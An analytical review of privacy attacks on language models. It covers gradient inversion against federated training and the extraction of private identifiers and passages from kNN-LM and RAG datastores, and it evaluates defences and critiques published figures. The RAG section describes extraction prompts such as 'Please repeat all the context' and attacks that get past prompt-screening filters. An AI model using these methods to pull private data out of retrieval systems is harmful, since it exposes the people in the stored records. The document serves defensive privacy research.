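On GPT-2, the attack's accuracy drops sharply once a batch contains more tokens than the model's hidden dimension. The near-perfect recovery of batches of 128 texts therefore comes from LLaMA-2 and from short texts, mostly example sentences and snippets of film reviews.

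Gupta and colleagues tested freezing on batches of at most 624 tokens (16 sentences of up to 39 tokens each), well within the range of *DAGER*'s attack. Most of the *DAGER* experiments trained models to classify sentences, but one tested GPT-2 on next-token prediction, the task used in FILM. The attack scored 99.6 on that test with 32 review sentences per batch.

Sending updates less often doesn't help much either. In federated averaging, a client trains on its text for a while and sends only the overall change in the weights. When the client made ten passes over 16 sentences before sending its update, the attack still scored 95.4.

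### Frozen embeddings with dropout

Dropout, which is part of ordinary training, could interfere with the subspace check. It switches off random parts of the network at each step, including parts of the input vectors in GPT-2's usual configuration. The attacker doesn't know which parts were switched off, so the vectors they check are no longer exact.

Feng, Ma and colleagues, in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2024), attacked models that had both frozen embeddings and active dropout. Their attack, GRAB, is a form of gradient matching that also estimates which parts of the network were switched off by dropout. It alternates this with a beam search that orders the recovered tokens, keeping the arrangement whose gradient fits best.

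On BERT base, a model that reads a whole sentence at once, GRAB reached a ROUGE-1 score of 87.7 for single CoLA sentences. The score fell to 54.9 for batches of 32 and to 39.7 for batches of 128. At 128 sentences, the score for pairs of adjacent words was 13.6, so the attacker mostly recovers isolated words. Feng and colleagues also score each sentence against its best match in the batch, which gives large batches more chances of accidental overlap.

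LAMP, the 2022 attack that Gupta and colleagues discussed but didn't run, scored 75.9 on the same single sentences, even though nobody had adapted it to frozen embeddings. Gupta and colleagues were therefore wrong, at least about LAMP, to argue that freezing would also stop earlier gradient inversion attacks because those attacks too depend on recovering the bag of words.

GRAB's results are hard to compare with FILM's because its targets are five to nine words long and its BERT model was learning to classify sentences rather than predict text. GRAB shows that freezing the word embeddings fails as a general defence, but DAGER better indicates what would happen with GPT-2.

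Pruning was no better a defense against GRAB than against FILM. GRAB still scored 85.9 with 99% of the gradient removed, because the attacker can see which entries are zero and ignore them.

### Mixed gradients

Work in 2026 has targeted large batches and noise, the two things that still hindered a passive attacker. To handle large batches, *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) treats a batch's gradient as a sum of a few sentence gradients. The attack uses the attention layers to shortlist tokens and builds many candidate sentences from them. It then computes each candidate's gradient and picks the small set whose gradients best add up to the one the server received. Li and Li test the attack on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, with an honest-but-curious server as the attacker.

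With eight long film reviews per batch on GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 88.4 on ROUGE-1, against 69.3 for DAGER. Li and Li also report recovering meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews. If these results hold up, the attacker no longer needs the batch to have fewer tokens than the model's width.

However, the comparison with older attacks needs checking. Li and Li say they re-implemented every rival method, but their GRAB scores for GPT-2 on CoLA, at batch sizes of one, two and four, are identical to the scores Feng and colleagues had published for BERT. Many of the figures they label ROUGE-L in one table also appear as ROUGE-2 in another. SOMP may still be the stronger attack, but we can't tell by how much from these tables.

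### Noise that the attacker can tolerate

Petrov and colleagues tested how much random noise the DAGER attack could withstand on single review sentences with GPT-2. Its score fell to 74.0 with noise of σ = 10⁻⁵, 20.7 at 10⁻⁴ and 5.6 at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The model's accuracy dropped from above 87% to below 80% only when the noise reached 10⁻³. Li and Li saw a similar decline for SOMP, to 9.6 at 5 × 10⁻⁴. Moderate noise seemed to stop the attacks before it badly hurt the model's accuracy.

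Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) narrowed that margin with *TIGER*. DAGER tests whether each token lies in the subspace, and noise can make it reject a correct token. TIGER starts from adjustable vectors and moves them gradually towards the subspace, so small errors affect it less. The server is again passive. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model that generates text, TIGER scored more than 70 on ROUGE-1 with noise of up to σ = 10⁻³, while DAGER recovered almost nothing. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, which reads whole sentences as BERT does, TIGER scored 60 on batches of up to 16 texts.

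The same σ has different effects in two models whose gradients differ in size. Setting σ also doesn't guarantee privacy by itself, because a guarantee depends on clipping each example's gradient and accounting for the noise over all of training. TIGER's result is a reason not to choose the noise level by checking that existing attacks fail, since a guarantee with a small ε also holds against attacks not yet invented.

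It is less clear how much such a guarantee reduces a model's usefulness. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, ε = 10 raised perplexity by 12%. Feng and colleagues found a much larger loss when they fine-tuned BERT on 8,551 sentences. The correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.25 while ε was still above two million, which is too high for any meaningful privacy guarantee. They attribute the drop to the small gradients of pretrained models, which noise easily swamps. But Gupta and colleagues' GPT-2 was pretrained too, so the loss probably depends heavily on the amount of data, the batch size and the limit on each gradient.

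### Hiding individual updates

In a common version of encrypted aggregation, each client adds a random mask to its gradient, chosen so that all the masks cancel when the server adds the gradients up. An eavesdropper on one client's connection sees only random numbers, and the server gets only the sum. FILM, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, would therefore have no usable gradient from which to recover text.

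The sum can still leak text, since it is the gradient of one large batch containing every client's text. If 100 clients each train on 16 sentences of 30 tokens, that batch has 48,000 tokens, far more than the width of any model in these studies. With eight hospitals it has 3,840, which is below LLaMA-2's width of 4,096, so the server could in principle apply DAGER to the sum. It would recover the sentences without learning which hospital each came from. SOMP is designed for larger mixtures of this kind.

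Gupta and colleagues, and later Feng and colleagues, set encryption aside as impractical without measuring its overhead. For a small group of institutions, the sensible course is to combine encryption with differential privacy, so that the server sees only a noisy sum.

Encryption also doesn't prevent the finished model from memorizing its training text. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025), Guo and colleagues extracted training text from models after federated training just by having them generate text, and larger models leaked more.

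## Does a private datastore leak more than fine-tuning, and what reduces the leak?

A firm that wants a language model to use its private email can fine-tune the model on the email, or leave the model unchanged and put the email in a datastore. Huang and colleagues tested each option, and both together, against an attacker who can only query the system.

They ran two attacks, both based on Carlini and colleagues' method of generating and ranking texts. The targeted attack uses prompts that often come before an identifier, such as "I can be reached at". It generates 10,000 texts and keeps the top 1,000. Its score is the number of different real phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses in those 1,000 texts. The untargeted attack starts from random pieces of web text, generates 100,000 continuations and keeps 5,000. A continuation counts as a recovered passage if its ROUGE-L score against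 the closest private text exceeds 0.5, so several versions of one much-forwarded email would all count.

| Model | Enron perplexity | Enron identifiers | Enron passages | Medical perplexity | Medical passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30.28 | 0 | 0 | 23.83 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on private text | 20.63 | 28 | 620 | 12.00 | 769 |
| Public model, private datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 | 9.70 | 122 |
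| Fine-tuned, private datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 | 6.61 | 812 |

In the worst case, the attack extracted 54 identifiers, about 1.4% of the 3,775 in the Enron training text. A larger model or a longer attack would probably expose more.

### The datastore against fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private datastore is a greater privacy concern than a privately fine-tuned model, but their Enron results are mixed. The datastore alone leaked seven more identifiers than fine-tuning alone, five of them web addresses, but 29 fewer passages. These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

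On the medical transcriptions, the datastore alone leaked less than a sixth as many passages as fine-tuning and had better perplexity. These figures contradict the Enron findings, although the paper's appendix presents them as confirmation.

The results show that a private datastore isn't a safe place for secrets. Adding one to a public model created a leak where there had been none, and adding one to a fine-tuned model increased every count. But a public model with a datastore leaked less than a fine-tuned model on most of these measures.

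One possible reason is that the datastore supplied at most half of each prediction. The rest came from a model that had never seen the private text, which makes a long passage harder to reproduce than a short phone number. Medical transcriptions also follow set headings and stock phrases, so a fine-tuned model might score above 0.5 just by imitating the format.

The choice of public model also matters. In the medical tests, the public model had apparently been trained on published patient summaries. The datastore system reached a perplexity of 9.70 with these summaries, compared with 14.75 with Wikipedia, without reducing the private patients' privacy.

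Two settings of the kNN-LM also affect the leak. Giving the datastore more weight (a higher λ) lowered perplexity but exposed more identifiers. Retrieving more neighbours lowered both perplexity and the number of identifiers exposed, because a small group of private entries could no longer dominate the prediction.

### Removing identifiers

The simplest defence is to delete the private items that software can recognise. Huang and colleagues tried replacing each identifier with GPT-2's end-of-text marker, a fixed dummy such as "123-456-789", or a random public identifier of the same kind.

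Cleaning the datastore isn't enough if the model has already trained on the original emails. A kNN-LM normally uses one encoder for both keys (stored contexts) and queries (prompts). The researchers used a separate encoder for each, so they could train one on cleaned text and the other on the original. Each cell below gives perplexity, then the number of identifiers recovered. Without any cleaning, the figures are 16.12 and 54.

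| Replacement | Both encoders cleaned | Only query encoder cleaned | Only key encoder cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text marker | 16.83 / 0 | 16.24 / 0 | 16.32 / 16 |
| Fixed dummy | 16.51 / 0 | 16.29 / 0 | 16.16 / 22 |
| Random public identifier | 16.38 / 0 | 16.29 / 1 | 16.20 / 23 |

Cleaning only the key encoder's training data fails because the query encoder also makes the ordinary next-word prediction that the system mixes with the datastore's prediction, so any phone number it has memorised can still appear in the output. The key encoder turns stored contexts into vectors and never produces text, so it can train on the original emails, which helps it match prompts to contexts.

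The lowest perplexity among the settings with no leak is 16.24, less than 1% above the uncleaned system's. The paper's conclusion instead cites 16.38, the lowest with both encoders cleaned. The single phone number that survived under random replacement may be a public number that also occurs in the emails.

These zeros cover only identifiers that the researchers could find with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text of a particular form. If they cleaned the emails with the same patterns, as seems likely, both the cleaning and the count missed any phone number in an unusual format. The test didn't cover names, street addresses or passwords. The paper also doesn't report how many whole passages the cleaned systems leak.

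### When the whole text is private

Deleting identifiers would not make a business plan or a patient's history harmless. To protect such text, Huang and colleagues tried filling the datastore with Wikipedia articles. They paired this datastore with encoders trained on private email, on public text, or on a mix of one public example for every 20 private ones.

| Datastore | Key encoder | Query encoder | Perplexity | Passages |
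|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | Private | 16.12 | 656 |
| None | – | Private | 20.63 | 620 |
| Public | Private | Private | 21.46 | 561 |
| Public | Mixed | Mixed | 21.10 | 601 |
| Public | Private | Mixed | 21.12 | 545 |
| Public | Mixed | Private | 21.43 | 498 |
| Public | Public | Private | 22.90 | 451 |
| Public | Private | Public | 31.57 | 54 |
| None | – | Public | 30.28 | 0 |

The researchers chose these methods because they considered the private datastore the main cause of leakage. But removing it eliminates only 36 of the 656 passages, and the other 620 come from the fine-tuned model.

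Using Wikipedia as the datastore also makes the predictions worse than using no datastore, since it contains little about how Enron employees write. The researchers always gave the datastore at least 10% of the weight, so it always affected the predictions. On the medical data, where the public datastore held patient summaries, it improved perplexity slightly, from 12.00 to 11.32, and passages fell from 769 to 759.

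The paper recommends a private key encoder with a public query encoder, which cuts leakage by 91.8% with what it calls "only a slight decrease in perplexity". Perplexity actually rises to 31.57. The original GPT-2, with no datastore and no private training, has a lower perplexity of 30.28 and leaks none of the private data, so on these figures a firm has no reason to choose the recommended setting.

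Mixed training gives smaller but more useful gains. With a mixed key encoder and a private query encoder, the system leaked 20% fewer passages than the fine-tuned model alone, while perplexity rose by 4%. Using mixed encoders for both roles, with the same public datastore, raised the number of leaked passages from 561 to 601.

The paper's conclusion also misstates the loss of usefulness from these methods. It reports a 24.1% loss at a perplexity of 21.12, but 24.1% is the reduction in leakage in the setting with a perplexity of 21.43. At 21.12, leakage falls by 16.9% and perplexity is 31% higher than in the fully private system.

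A public model with a private datastore looks better than most of these combinations. On Enron, it had a lower perplexity than every system with a purely public datastore, and it leaked 591 passages. On the medical data, it leaked 122, compared with 759 for a fine-tuned model with a public datastore. The natural next test would be a public model with a cleaned private datastore, which the paper doesn't include.

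### Private training with a private datastore

DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, limits what the model learns from any one email. It doesn't protect emails in the datastore, because the system reads them again for every prediction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a DP-trained model with a private datastore therefore has no overall privacy guarantee.

At ε = 10, this combination leaked 44 identifiers and 651 passages, hardly fewer than without the noise, at a perplexity of 17.55. (The paper's table prints this ε as 5, but the text shows that it should be 10.) At ε = 5, the leak fell to seven identifiers and 54 passages, but perplexity rose to 29.17, compared with 18.41 for the untrained GPT-2 with the same datastore. The noise probably damaged the encoder so badly that it no longer found relevant emails.

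In another test, an attack still recovered 540 passages from a system trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10. The researchers blame the private datastore, but the datastore in that test was public. The private emails entered only through the noisy training, so the guarantee should have covered the whole system. An ε of 10 may be too loose. The guarantee also applies to single training examples, so it is weaker for an email that many employees forwarded, which appears in many examples. Some of the 540 passages may be stock phrases that reveal nothing about anyone.

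### Documents in the prompt

Unlike a kNN-LM, most retrieval systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant documents and places their text in the language model's prompt. An attacker can simply ask the model to repeat that text.

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extracted private data with two-part prompts. The first part, such as "My phone number is", steers the search, and the second is a command such as "Please repeat all the context". With 250 prompts against a store of Enron emails, they extracted 205 identifiers from a system using GPT-3.5-turbo and 256 from one using Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues had found 54 in 10,000 generated texts, though with a much smaller model.

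*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) compares a kNN-LM with a RAG system, using GPT-2 on Enron. The kNN-LM leaked 13 identifiers, all web addresses, while the RAG system leaked 217, including 125 phone numbers. The kNN-LM gave the datastore only 10% of the weight and retrieved 1,024 neighbours, both of which reduce leakage.

The order reversed on European court cases with a small Llama 3 model, where the kNN-LM leaked 83% and RAG 38%. But the model scored 33% there with no datastore, so the measure must also count text that didn't come from the datastore.

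The main warning of the 2023 paper therefore holds for RAG: private text can leak from a datastore even if no model was trained on it. Removing identifiers before storage should still work for those that can be detected. Separate encoders are less relevant because a RAG system already uses one model to search and another to write. Retrieving more items reduces the leak in a kNN-LM, but when Zeng and colleagues raised the number of documents retrieved in RAG from one to four, the leak stayed about the same or grew slightly.

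They also found that retrieval can protect the model's own training data. GPT-Neo 1.3B, which had trained on the Enron emails, leaked 245 email addresses when used alone and at most four when the system added unrelated documents to the prompt. Huang and colleagues saw a much weaker effect with a public datastore, which reduced the number of leaked passages from 620 to 561. If the added documents are private, however, they can leak instead. With a different email collection in the store, the model leaked 65 phone numbers from that collection.

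### Filters and ordinary questions

Developers can try to block requests to repeat documents, or limit what the system retrieves. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks against four such defences on four datasets, including Enron.

A language model that screened incoming prompts stopped most attempts by five of the six attacks. It failed against IKEA, which uses ordinary-looking questions and no requests to copy text. IKEA obtains paraphrases, so it scores lower on measures of copied text, but a paraphrase of a medical record can still reveal the diagnosis.

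The strongest defence was to retrieve only documents above a minimum similarity to the prompt. A strict threshold cut retrieval almost to zero for nearly every attack, but it also kept many relevant documents from legitimate users. Asking the model to summarise reduced verbatim copying. But Zeng and colleagues had found that while summaries roughly halved the recovery of whole passages, they sometimes exposed more identifiers, because a good summary keeps the important details.

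Attacks are improving too. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks as extracting little data, and extracts more by estimating which topics the datastore covers and varying the prompts accordingly.

Yao and colleagues propose a defence that changes the search. They multiply document and prompt vectors by the same secret random matrix, which roughly preserves similarity but can change which document ranks first. On Enron, this cut the RAG leak from 217 identifiers to three and raised perplexity from 1.58 to 2.05. It is hard to see why it works so well, because the system still places the original text of some relevant document in the prompt, and an attacker who wants any phone number doesn't need a particular person's. The method has no formal guarantee, so other researchers need to reproduce the result.

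### Guarantees for more than one answer

Huang and colleagues pointed out that every query to a private datastore causes some privacy loss, an idea that has become central to work on differentially private RAG. These systems add noise to the answers because the private text enters when the system is used, not during training.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, have a model answer the question 80 times, each time with a different retrieved document. They count the words in the answers and release the most common ones only if a noisy test shows that no single document could have changed the list. The model then writes its final answer from those keywords alone. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the score on one set of questions rose from 21.67 without retrieval to 25.18 at ε = 8. That guarantee covers only one answer, and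 under the simplest accounting, 100 answers would bring the total ε to 800, which guarantees practically nothing.

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget and draws on it only when a question uses that document. In the main tests, the system retired each document after one use. It answered 100 questions at a total ε of 10, usually better than a model without retrieval. Counting the privacy loss of every question separately required an ε above 1,000 for similar quality. The method works best when questions concern different documents, because the best sources for a repeated question may already be retired.

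Zhang, a co-author of that paper, points out in *From One Query to Many* (2026) that such guarantees usually protect individual documents rather than people. For a patient with 20 records, an ε of 10 per document guarantees only an ε of 200 for the patient. Many systems also show users their source passages, which voids the guarantee whatever the ε.

Another approach is to add the noise once, when building the datastore, so that later queries cause no further privacy loss. Abouelenein and Torki (2026) do this in *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* for a datastore of keys and values, the kind a kNN-LM uses. They group similar keys, count how often each value occurs in a group, and publish only noisy counts. At ε = 5, accuracy fell by an average of 2.6%.

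Their tests sorted texts into two to 14 categories, with one entry per text. A kNN-LM based on GPT-2 would need a noisy count for each of 50,257 possible next tokens in every group, and most of the true counts would be zero. A 200-token email would also contribute about 200 entries, so protecting the whole email at the same ε would take about 200 times as much noise.
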